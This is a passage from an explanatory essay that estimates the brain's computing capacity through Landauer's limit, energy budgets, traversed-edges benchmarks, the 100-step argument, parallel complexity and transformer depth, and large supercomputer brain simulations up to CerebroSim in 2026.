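In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always takes some energy. Suppose a machine resets a one-bit memory cell to 0, whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states and is now in one, so its entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. At temperature T, the machine must therefore give off at least kT ln 2 of heat.

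Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Twenty watts is 20 joules per second, enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts the brain's power at 12 watts, which makes little difference, since the maximum is then 4 × 10^21.

A real brain almost certainly erases far fewer bits than this. If 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses every second, the brain uses about 2 × 10^-13 joules per arrival, which is enough energy to erase some 70 million bits at Landauer's minimum.

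### From erasures to FLOP/s

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase with the energy it uses. What Carlsmith calls the limit method converts this into a bound on FLOP/s with the additional assumption that a computer can match the brain's performance using no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. If that assumption holds, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

This assumption is generous for ordinary arithmetic. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the sum starts with 64 bits and ends with 32, so it loses about 32 bits for a single FLOP. If all the useful computation in the brain lost about 32 bits per FLOP, the limit would be about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

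The result is an upper bound rather than an estimate because the calculation uses only the brain's power consumption and temperature. The brain may do far less computation than its energy use would allow. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, as the counting method suggests, the bound is seven million times the computing power needed.

The assumption can fail because some physical processes use almost no energy but take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. The planets lose very little energy as they orbit the Sun, but predicting their positions takes many FLOPs. The same is true of molecules jostling in a cell, so Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^43 FLOP/s for simulating single molecules doesn't contradict Landauer's limit. Their figure of 10^22 FLOP/s for neurons divided into compartments is also slightly above the bound. The limit method therefore can't rule out any figure for emulation.

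For task matching, the energy bound can rule out a good deal. If a computer needed the 10^25 FLOP/s of a model with all the cell's small molecules to do what people do, the brain would have to get the benefit of more than 1,000 FLOPs from each bit it erased, even if it erased as many bits as its energy allows. The brain shows little sign of such efficiency, since it spends enough energy on each spike arrival to erase 70 million bits. It is still physically possible, because the brain might use some process that digital computers can imitate only with a great deal of computation.

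Reversible computing is another possible exception. A program that replaces the numbers a and b with their sum loses information, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. If it keeps a as well as the sum, it can recover b by subtraction, so it has erased nothing. A computer that worked entirely in steps that erase nothing would have no minimum energy per operation. According to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, this may work in principle but is unlikely to at the speeds processors need.

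The bound of 7 × 10^21 useful operations per second would fail if the brain computed reversibly, but neurons don't seem to work that way. After a spike, a neuron's voltage returns to roughly the same level whichever inputs caused the spike, and between spikes the effect of earlier inputs leaks away, so the cell constantly loses information. Reversible computing may matter more for future machines, which might use it to do more than the bound allows with the brain's 20 watts of power.

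Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than the limit method allows, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive. He relies on several related arguments, not all of which depend directly on Landauer's principle, and on the lower estimates that other methods give. Some, but not all, of the experts he consulted were quite confident in these arguments.

### How the brain divides its energy

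Lennie's 2003 energy budget, the source of the low firing rates discussed earlier, also breaks down energy use in the neocortex. As Carlsmith reports it, neurons use 28% of the energy to maintain their resting voltage, 13% to produce spikes, and another 13% to pump back the sodium and potassium that spikes let through. Glia use 10% to maintain their resting voltage.

Carlsmith tried using the brain's energy budget to estimate how much computation learning needs. Ordinary signaling takes 54% of the energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, adding learning would less than double the computation needed for signaling alone. He calls this reasoning very naive, since a process that uses little energy may still take many FLOPs to model. Still, given this budget, it would be somewhat surprising if learning accounted for 99% of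 the brain's computation.

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy differently, into communication and computation. They counted both spikes and the release of chemicals at synapses as communication, and found that it uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, which models the brain's main visual area, uses this result to argue against the idea that the brain represents the world with many neurons firing at low rates. If sending signals takes so much energy, a few neurons firing at high rates may be better.

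Applying this ratio would lower Landauer's bound, but the result would depend on what counts as computation. If the ratio held for the whole brain and nothing else used energy, computation would use one thirty-sixth of 20 watts, or 0.56 watts, enough for about 1.9 × 10^20 erasures per second. The counting method includes a spike's effect at a synapse in the arithmetic, while Levy and Calvert count the chemical release that produces it as communication. The bound based on all 20 watts is looser but doesn't depend on this choice.

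Computers also use most of their energy to move data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures from the engineer Bill Dally and colleagues: about 2 × 10^-14 joules to add two 32-bit numbers, and about 1.3 × 10^-9 joules, roughly 64,000 times as much, to fetch them from memory. At those rates, 10^15 additions per second would take 20 watts, the same as a brain uses. Fetching both numbers from memory every time would take another 1.3 million watts. Programs avoid much of this fetching by reusing numbers already close to the processor, but a brain model with 10^14 synapses has little to reuse, because each synapse has its own weight and is inactive most of the time.

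### Traversed edges per second

Because moving data takes so many resources, the traffic between neurons may be a better measure of the brain's computing power than its arithmetic. According to *Beyond scaling*, the wiring needed to connect points on the cortical sheet grows faster than the sheet itself, so larger brains have to devote more of their resources to communication.

The usual measure of a computer's performance on this kind of work is traversed edges per second (TEPS). A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. In the Graph500 benchmark, a computer builds a huge artificial graph and searches it, starting at one vertex and following every edge to its neighbors, then every edge from those neighbors, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. *854.graph500_s*, from the benchmark publisher SPEC, explains that the test was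 originally for the US Department of Defense, which needed to choose computers for data-heavy tasks that tests of arithmetic speed didn't cover.

The brain can't run the benchmark, but it is a graph, with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges, and a spike that passes through a synapse traverses an edge. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used this to derive the AI Impacts estimate:

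Low: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS

High: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Most of the 36-fold range comes from the firing rate. The American supercomputer Sequoia had the best score on the benchmark at the time, 2.3 × 10^13, so Grace concluded that the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

The leader is now eos-dfw, a cluster of 8,192 graphics processors in a commercial data center in Dallas. According to NVIDIA, which makes the processors, it reached 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS for the November 2025 list, about 18 times Sequoia's score. It was still first in June 2026, according to MEXT's *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings from Japan's science ministry. The cluster's score is 23 times Grace's low figure for the brain and about two thirds of her high one.

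This doesn't mean that eos-dfw could run a human brain model in real time. Its record was on a graph with 2.2 trillion vertices, 26 times the number of neurons in the brain, and 35 trillion edges, a ninth to a fifth of Grace's synapse counts. In some ways the benchmark is harder than a brain. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, says that a few of the graph's vertices have very many connections and most have few, as in a social network. Many of the brain's connections, by contrast, join neurons that are close together, so a program can put both neurons on the same processor and avoid sending a message.

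The benchmark has looser timing requirements than a real-time brain simulation. At its record speed, eos-dfw would take about 86 milliseconds to search the whole graph, and its software gains much of its speed by collecting small messages and sending them together. In that time, a real-time simulation with one-millisecond steps would have to complete 86 exchanges of spikes, each in time to update the receiving neurons. It would also have to update the receiving neuron for every spike, whereas the search mainly records which vertices it has reached.

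### Turning traffic into FLOP/s

Carlsmith's communication method uses the amount of communication within the brain as evidence of its computing capacity. He discusses it only briefly and included it mainly to encourage further work. He thinks such estimates may well prove informative, but he hadn't checked them.

One way to estimate the brain's FLOP/s from its TEPS is to assume that the brain has the same balance between arithmetic and communication as a supercomputer. You then divide the machine's FLOP/s by its TEPS and multiply the result by Grace's TEPS figures for the brain. The table shows the results for Sequoia and for Fugaku, which led the Graph500 list before eos-dfw. The FLOP/s figures are from MEXT and measure speed on a standard arithmetic test. The TEPS figures are from Grace for Sequoia, RIKEN for Fugaku in 2020, and Graph500 for Fugaku in 2025.

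| Machine | FLOP/s | TEPS | FLOPs per edge | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2015 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 710 | 1.3 × 10^16 to 4.5 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku, 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 4,300 | 7.7 × 10^16 to 2.7 × 10^18 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 2,200 | 3.9 × 10^16 to 1.4 × 10^18 |

All three ranges are well above 10^15, but they are weak evidence that the counting method is too low. Fugaku's score on the benchmark doubled between 2020 and 2025. The machine was the same, so the gain presumably came from better programming and a larger graph. This halved the estimate for the brain, although nothing about the brain had changed. The ratio also reflects the fact that engineers build supercomputers mostly for arithmetic. If the brain needs only the 1 to 100 FLOPs that the counting method allows for a spike's effect at a synapse, its ratio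 would be much lower than Fugaku's, which is thousands of FLOPs per edge.

The communication method therefore can't set an upper or lower limit on the FLOP/s needed, but it can rule out that the brain's spike traffic is far beyond any existing machine. Even with Grace's higher synapse count, the average neuron would have to fire about 13 times a second for the brain to reach ten times eos-dfw's record, and the highest of the energy budgets discussed earlier allows only about 4 times a second.

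## The argument that sequential programs are too slow to work as the brain does

Energy and traffic bear on how much the brain computes in a second, while an argument from the early 1980s concerns how much of that computing can happen one step after another. If the argument is right, the brain has time for only about a hundred sequential steps when it recognizes a face or a word, so a program that needs millions can't be working the way the brain does.

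The argument came from connectionists, researchers who model the mind with networks of simple units that resemble neurons. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard of the University of Rochester made it in a 1982 article. *Rochester Connectionist Papers* (Feldman, Ballard and colleagues, 1985), their group's bibliography, lists that article as the basic reference. Feldman named the argument the "100-step program" constraint in 1985, and David Rumelhart and James McClelland brought it to a much wider audience in 1986.

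### The premises

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, give a compact version. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs.
2. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second.
3. Each step of the brain's computation takes at least as long as one neuron's response.
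4. So these tasks take at most about a hundred steps in sequence. At 5 milliseconds per step, half a second allows exactly 100.
5. The best AI programs for such tasks were much less general than people and still needed millions of steps.

The argument implies that the brain must do many things at once. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used it to reject a common picture of the brain as an ordinary computer, in which a central interpreter fetches an item from passive memory, acts on it, and fetches the next. He thought such an interpreter would be too slow by many orders of magnitude if it were built from neurons.

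The figure of 100 steps is rough. It would be 50 at 10 milliseconds per step and 500 at 1 millisecond, and the eye and muscles also take up part of the half second. None of this changes the conclusion much, because hundreds of steps are still far fewer than millions.

Premise 3 is the weakest because it isn't obvious what counts as a step. Adding two 32-bit numbers is one step for a processor but several for the logic gates inside it, and a neuron with active dendrites may also do more in one response than a simple unit does. Neurons also have no common clock. A cell that is already close to its threshold can fire very soon after a new input arrives, so signals may go around a loop of neurons in less time than the sum of the neurons' full response times.

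The firing rates discussed earlier independently support the conclusion. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the average neuron fires less than once in half a second, so it can't be working through a long list of instructions. But with 86 billion neurons, about 43 to 430 million spikes occur every 5 milliseconds. A hundred steps are also enough for information to spread widely. If each neuron contacted 1,000 others and no two shared a contact, a signal could reach 10^12 cells, more than the brain has, in four steps.

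Feldman and colleagues illustrate this kind of computation with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The flip takes less than half a second and changes the apparent depth of every corner. Their model has 26 units, which represent the corners, the relative depths of pairs of corners, and the two whole cubes. Units that fit the same orientation excite each other, and each unit inhibits the unit for the conflicting interpretation. The network settles into one consistent interpretation without any unit controlling the others.

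The brain can't always save time by adding neurons, however, so a theory of vision has to fit the number of neurons as well as the number of steps. About a million fibers lead from each eye. Feldman points out that testing for a line between every pair of points on the retina, with a separate unit for each pair, would take 10^12 units, ten times the number of neurons he assumed for the whole brain.

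### Can a sequential machine do it at all?

People have used the argument to support three different claims: that a sequential machine can't compute what the brain does, that it can't do so fast enough, and that nobody could write the program by hand.

A sequential program can almost certainly compute whatever the brain computes. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation that someone can specify step by step, given enough memory and time. It can imitate a parallel network by visiting the units one by one, computing each unit's new state from the old states of its neighbors, and writing the result in a separate list. After it has visited every unit, the new list replaces the old one and the next round begins. The outcome is the same as if all the units had changed at once.

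Connectionists routinely simulated brain-like networks on conventional computers. According to Feldman and colleagues' bibliography, an early Rochester simulator ran on a VAX, an ordinary computer of the time. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart also describes simulating such networks on computers that work quite differently from them. He accepts that one could build a serial computer out of neuron-like units, though it would exceed the 100-step limit for all but the simplest processes.

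A digital computer rounds its numbers, but it can represent a neuron's continuous voltage to as many digits as the modeler wants, and it can imitate the neuron's partly random behavior by drawing random numbers. Universality applies to the brain unless the brain depends on some process that no computer can approximate, and there is no good evidence of such a process.

### Can it do it fast enough?

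Suppose a brain model needs 10^15 operations for each second of brain time, the event-driven estimate from the counting method. A single processor that does 10^10 operations per second would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to simulate one second. At the lowest estimate of 10^13 operations, it would take about 17 minutes. At 10^18, with every synapse updated each millisecond, it would take a little over three years.

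A faster processor alone could not close this gap. To do 10^15 operations per second strictly in sequence, it would have to finish each one in 10^-15 seconds. Light travels only 0.0003 millimeters in that time, so the processor could not fetch a number from the other side of a chip before the next operation was due. For brain models of this size, the claim about speed is therefore true of any single sequential processor that anyone is likely to build, but it does not rule out using thousands of ordinary processors together.

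The argument also has little force against a computer that only has to match what people do. In half a second, the same processor can do 5 billion operations in sequence, 50 million times as many as the brain's hundred steps. It could run a recognition program with a million sequential steps in a tenth of a millisecond. The 100-step limit applies to explanations of how the brain recognizes a face, not to computers that recognize faces in some other way.

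A computer can run a program that nobody wrote, so whether anyone could write the program by hand is a separate question from whether it would run fast enough. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, considered learning the most persuasive attraction of connectionist networks, since training could replace wiring by hand. How far this works has to be judged from the evidence on trained systems.

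### Whether the limit applies to programs or only to hardware

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published a critique of connectionism. They argued that thinking works on symbols built from parts, as sentences are built from words, and that a theory of thought should describe these symbols and the rules for handling them. They saw the way neurons carry out the rules as a question of implementation.

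Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the 100-step argument, too, was only about implementation. In their view, it shows that the brain doesn't run a symbolic program the way an electronic computer does, which nobody believed. The same program runs at very different speeds on different machines, so we can't infer from the speed of neurons which program the brain runs unless we know how neurons carry out its basic operations. One operation on symbols might take a single neural step. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that firing might not always be the relevant event in the brain, in which case counting neural responses wouldn't rule out any program. A symbolic program also doesn't have to apply its rules one at a time, since several processors can work on different symbols at once.

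Chater and Oaksford agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant. Their example is a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first until the second is 0. Adding a million and a million this way takes a million repetitions, but most people know the answer in under a second. The 100-step limit therefore rules out an algorithm the brain might have used, not just a type of hardware. The procedure would still be too slow if the true limit were 10,000 steps.

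They also rejected any appeal to Turing machines, because the universal machine is allowed unlimited time and the dispute is about what people do in real time. They argued that if there were an obvious way to run standard symbolic systems in a hundred steps, programmers would already be using it, since it would be just as useful in ordinary computing.

The addition example is convincing, but it rules out one particular procedure, not symbolic programs in general. Chater and Oaksford object that symbolic programs typically need millions of operations, but they are counting operations on conventional computers. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the brain's basic operations may be much more powerful. Neither side's argument yields a figure for FLOP/s, because each of a hundred sequential steps could involve a thousand operations or a trillion.

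### Work, depth and the number of processors

Computer scientists distinguish the *work* of a computation, which is the total number of operations, from its *depth*, which is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding 16 numbers takes 15 additions, so the work is 15. Adding them in 8 pairs at once, then adding the 8 results in 4 pairs, and so on, takes 4 rounds, so the depth is 4. Keeping a running total takes the same work but has a depth of 15. Depth therefore depends on the method. Adding a million and a million by counting has a depth of at least a million, while adding them digit by digit takes a handful of steps.

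In 1974, Richard Brent showed how work and depth limit the running time. If a computation has work W and depth D, then p processors can finish it in at most

W/p + D

rounds, where each processor does one operation per round. To see why, sort the operations into D layers so that each depends only on earlier layers. With w operations in a layer, p processors need w/p rounds, rounded up, which adds less than one extra round. Summed over all the layers, this gives at most W/p rounds for the work and D for the rounding. No method of sharing out the same operations can take fewer than W/p rounds, or fewer than D, so the bound is never more than about twice the best possible time.

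For one second of the brain model above, W is 10^15. Suppose the program uses time steps of 1 millisecond and each neuron has up to 10,000 inputs. Adding them in pairs takes 14 rounds, and updating the voltage takes a few more, say 20 in all. With 1,000 time steps, D is 20,000. If each processor does 10^10 operations per second, the bound gives:

| Processors | Rounds, at most | Time for one brain-second |
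|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 10^10 | 1 second |
| 10^9 | 1.02 × 10^6 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Unlimited | 20,000 | 2 microseconds |

A hundred thousand processors would be enough to run the model in real time, and depth would hardly matter until there were billions. The model is almost ideally parallel, as expected for a simulation of a device with billions of slow parts. But the bound assumes that a processor can use another's result immediately. On real machines, delays between processors limit speed long before depth does.

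Most programs also contain parts that their authors have not made parallel, such as reading in data or combining results on one processor. A rule that goes back to Gene Amdahl in 1967 gives the effect. If a fraction s of the running time on one processor is strictly sequential and the rest divides perfectly among p processors, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

If 1% of the brain program is sequential, 1,000 processors give a speedup of 1/(0.01 + 0.00099), or about 91. Unlimited processors give a speedup of 100, which cuts the 28 hours to 17 minutes. Real time requires a speedup of 100,000, which is possible only if less than 0.001% of the program is sequential. The model easily allows this, because its depth is only 2 × 10^-11 of its work. Whether a particular program achieves it depends on how well its programmers have divided the work among processors.

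### Problems that seem to resist parallel solution

Some problems, such as working out the final output of a large circuit of logic gates, seem to have no shallow method. A gate's output isn't known until its inputs are known, and the circuit may be one long chain. Some circuits have shortcuts, but nobody has found one that works for all circuits.

Theorists express this as a question about two classes of problem, P and NC. P contains the problems that a sequential machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC contains those that a parallel machine with a reasonable number of processors can solve in far fewer rounds, no more than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size. For an input of a million items, whose logarithm to base 2 is about 20, this might mean 400 rounds instead of millions of steps. Every problem in NC is also in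 P, because a single processor can do all the work in turn. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC.

In 1975, Richard Ladner proved that if evaluating circuits is in NC, then so is everything in P. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give fast parallel methods for thousands of other problems, but no one has found such a method despite decades of looking. This is the main reason for believing that P and NC differ, though as of late 2026 there still seems to be no proof either way.

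Even a proof that they differ would not mean that recognizing a face is inherently sequential, because the theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. If the 100-step argument is right, the brain does everything it can do in half a second by methods about a hundred neural steps deep. Long chains of steps are more likely to be needed for tasks that people do slowly, such as a long calculation or working out a sequence of chess moves, and a minute of thought leaves room for 12,000 steps of 5 milliseconds.

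### What networks of fixed depth can compute

The same theory applies to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the words at once, so one pass is a chain of steps whose length doesn't depend on the length of the input.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a single pass through the network can therefore compute only what a threshold circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute. They assumed that the network calculates with limited precision, using a number of digits that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. Threshold circuits consist of units that switch on when enough of their inputs are active, so they are a simple model of what a brain might do in a fraction of a second.

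Such circuits probably can't keep track of five cups through a long enough list of shuffles. The problem doesn't need a long chain of steps, since combining neighboring shuffles in pairs, as in the addition of 16 numbers, handles 1,024 shuffles in only 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few layers. This limit is only probable because it also rests on an unproved belief, that fixed-depth threshold circuits are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve the problem if their layers repeat a number of times proportional to that logarithm.

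Language models can also gain depth by writing out intermediate steps. The model produces one word or part of a word, adds it to the input, and runs all its layers again. A 100-layer network that writes 1,000 of these pieces can carry out a chain of computation up to 100,000 layers long. In 2024, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In principle, a transformer that writes enough steps can therefore solve every problem in P. They also trained small transformers on problems such as combining shuffles and evaluating circuits. Writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for networks with few layers.

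Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Each written piece also conveys little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 possible pieces. If later steps need anything else, the model must get it from calculations it has kept from earlier positions or work it out again.

In 2025, Yuxi Liu and colleagues generalized such results into the serial scaling hypothesis. They argued that for some problems, more parallel computation can't replace a longer chain of steps, so progress will require models and hardware that do more in sequence. Their examples include many-step mathematical reasoning and predicting the motion of many interacting bodies. The formal part of their case depends on the belief that some problems in P have no fast parallel method, and it is hard to know how many practical problems are among them. Even if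 a problem has no fast parallel method for finding the exact answer, it may have one for finding a good approximation.

Simulating a brain over a long period resembles the example of interacting bodies, because each state depends on the one just before. More processors can shorten the time each step takes, but they can't reduce the number of steps unless someone finds a way to jump ahead. At 20,000 sequential operations per second of brain time, simulating a year requires 6 × 10^11 operations in sequence. Even with unlimited processors and no delays between them, that would take about a minute.

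## Simulations run on supercomputers

A brain model has little depth relative to its work, so in theory enough processors could run it far faster than real time. But this assumes that processors can use each other's results immediately. A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, called nodes, which each have their own memory and can share results only by sending messages over a network. The time spent sending these messages and fetching synapses from memory largely determines how fast a brain simulation runs.

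### One cycle of a simulation

Before a run starts, the program divides the neurons among the nodes. It usually keeps each synapse on the same node as the neuron that receives its signals. So when a neuron fires, its node only has to send that neuron's number, and the other nodes look up which of their neurons it connects to. A neuron with 1,000 targets on ten other nodes needs ten messages instead of 1,000.

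The program then repeats one cycle for every time step:

1. Each node updates the voltages of its own neurons, using the input due at this step, and lists the neurons that fire.
2. The nodes exchange their lists of spikes.
3. For each spike it receives, a node looks up the synapses between the sender and its own neurons.
4. It adds each synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input for the step at which the signal is due.

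Suppose neuron 5 connects to neuron 812 on another node, with a weight of 0.3 and a delay of 2 milliseconds. If each step is 0.1 milliseconds, the delay is 20 steps. When neuron 5 fires at step 100, the node that holds neuron 812 adds 0.3 to the input that neuron 812 will get at step 120.

Each node must wait for the spikes it needs before it can continue, so the slowest node limits the speed of the whole simulation. The brain's uneven wiring makes this worse. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the 86-billion-neuron network that Lu's group ran on graphics processors (GPUs). The group built it from brain scans, which divide the tissue into small cubes called voxels, and some voxels sent out up to 35 times as many connections as others. An algorithm that put strongly connected neurons on the same GPU cut traffic on the busiest links by up to half. An artificial network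 in which each voxel connected to only two neighbors ran much faster than the brain-like one. A speed record set with simple wiring is therefore weak evidence of how fast a realistic brain model would run.

### Delays and the order of the steps

The nodes don't have to exchange spikes after every step, because signals take time to travel between neurons. If the shortest delay between neurons on different nodes is 1 millisecond, a spike can't affect another node for ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds. So each node can run ten steps on its own and then send all its spikes at once, which cuts the number of exchanges tenfold without changing the result.

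MONET, a Japanese simulation program, exchanges spikes twice per shortest delay between neurons instead of once, but its nodes can keep calculating while the messages travel. If the shortest delay is 1 millisecond, MONET sends the spikes from the first half-millisecond while the nodes calculate the second. No neuron needs those spikes until the third half-millisecond begins.

Even with delays, the simulation must still compute its steps in order, because each step depends on the ones before it. A thousand nodes can share the work of one step, but they can't work on different steps at the same time.

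This puts a limit on speed that doesn't depend on the number of processors. Suppose each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and the exchange after it takes 10 microseconds. A second of brain time then needs 10,000 exchanges in a row, which take 10,000 × 10 microseconds = 0.1 seconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the slowdown factor couldn't fall below 0.1, so the simulation could run at most at ten times real time. With one exchange every ten steps, the limit would be a hundred times real time.

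Running faster than real time would be useful because many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months, as Wang and Aimone (2024) note in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. At a slowdown factor of 0.1, simulating 30 days would take three days. At a factor of 65, the lowest that Lu's group achieved with its full network, it would take more than five years.

Large simulations are still far from the limit. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, timed a model of a marmoset's cortex with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses. Their program took 13 seconds on 174 nodes to run 15,000 steps of 0.1 milliseconds each. It therefore took about 0.87 milliseconds per step, which is 8.7 times slower than real time. CORTEX, the program they built on, spent over 70% of its run time on communication and waiting.

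Adding nodes can even slow a simulation down. NEST, a program widely used in neuroscience, took 72 seconds to run the same model on 58 nodes and 295 seconds on 174. The slowdown presumably occurred because each node had less to calculate but had to wait for more nodes.

Feng and colleagues reduced the waiting by letting each node continue before all the spikes for the current step have arrived. The node saves its neurons' recent states. If a spike arrives late, the node returns the affected neurons to their earlier state and recalculates the steps since then. If one of them now fires at a different time, the node sends the new spike and a correction that cancels the old one. The nodes still synchronize every 20 steps. The program ran up to 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX. Synchronizing less often didn't help, because the nodes had to redo more and more work. Each neuron's steps still have to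 be calculated in order.

### The largest runs

The table shows how simulations have grown since 2013. Digital Brain is the platform from Lu's group, and CerebroSim is a program from Sun Yat-sen University in China.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown factor | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | 82,944 nodes | 2,480 | Brain-like wiring |
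| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Learning, signal delays, most of each neuron's inputs |
| Mouse cortex, November 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartmental, hundreds of compartments each | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 | Learning, neuromodulators, detailed sensory input |
| CerebroSim, September 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated | Learning |

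Neuron count is a poor guide to how demanding a simulation is. In another run on the K computer, a Japanese group simulated a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, about four fifths of the brain's total. But Lu and colleagues estimate that the cerebellum has only about 85 synapses per neuron. At that rate, the model would have had about 6 trillion synapses, roughly half as many as the network with 1.86 billion neurons.

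Software has also mattered a lot. The K computer took about 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity in the 2013 network. In 2019, a different program on the same computer took 322 seconds to simulate one second of activity in a network with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, using only 63,504 nodes. Each node handled about 22 times as many synapses per second as in the earlier run. Some of the gain presumably came from the later network's wiring, which depended on the distance between neurons, so more of the traffic could stay within a node or pass between neighboring nodes.

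#### The Digital Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes the Digital Brain run, which appeared in a journal in December 2024. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory, which determined how many neurons it could hold. The time step was 1 millisecond. In a small test network, voltages computed with this step differed by about 5% after one second from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error grew in longer runs.

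The stated total of 47.8 trillion synapses probably counts every connection twice, because each connection acts through two types of receptor. Neurons in the model have about 1,000 inputs each, or 100 in the cerebellum, which adds up to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the stated total. The model's cortex has about 16 trillion connections, a tenth of the 164 trillion synapses in a real neocortex.

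The slowdown factor was 65 when the average neuron fired 7 times a second, 79 at 15 times, and 119 at 30. From the lowest rate to the highest, the number of spikes rose more than fourfold, but the run time less than doubled. A straight line through the results suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds needed to simulate one second at the lowest rate would remain if no neuron fired. The brain's true average rate is probably lower than 7 spikes per second, but using a more realistic rate would not have made this simulation much faster.

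Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that spike exchange is also the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons on GPUs. Their GPU version of NEST stores every synapse individually. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. To plan for larger ones, they had four GPUs build their share of a much bigger network, without running it, and measured the memory used. Based on such tests, they expect JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer in Germany (more than 10^18 FLOP/s), to have enough memory for 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They did not measure how fast a network of that size would run.

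#### The mouse cortex

The mouse cortex simulation had about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the Digital Brain, but modeled each one in far more detail. According to the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, the model covers 86 connected brain regions and simulates the voltage and ion flow within each cell's branches.

The run simulated 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes. Each node had about 62 neurons, little more than one for each of its 48 cores. Once every core has a single neuron, adding cores can't speed up the simulation unless the program splits individual neurons across cores.

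This run also gives a rare measurement of how much arithmetic detailed neurons take in practice. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated performance of 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s for it. If the machine kept this up for the 32 seconds it took to simulate each second of brain activity, it did about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOPs per neuron per simulated second, some 20,000 times the count for a Hodgkin–Huxley point neuron. At the same rate, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22 for neurons divided into compartments. The figure for a human brain might well be lower, since most of its neurons are small cells in the cerebellum.

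Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If the work grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating each second of brain activity would take about 21,000 seconds, or six hours.

### How CerebroSim works

Wang and Aimone noted that the Digital Brain had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of an exascale machine's computing power. They concluded that the largest supercomputers were roughly the right size to model every synapse. CerebroSim comes closer to doing so than any earlier run, though its 100 trillion synapses are fewer than the neocortex alone contains.

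The simulation ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen with 22,680 nodes. Feng and colleagues used 18,432 of them, with a total of 11.2 million processor cores. Each node ran 16 processes, which are copies of the program that each handle a share of the neurons, for a total of 294,912 processes.

#### Sending very small messages

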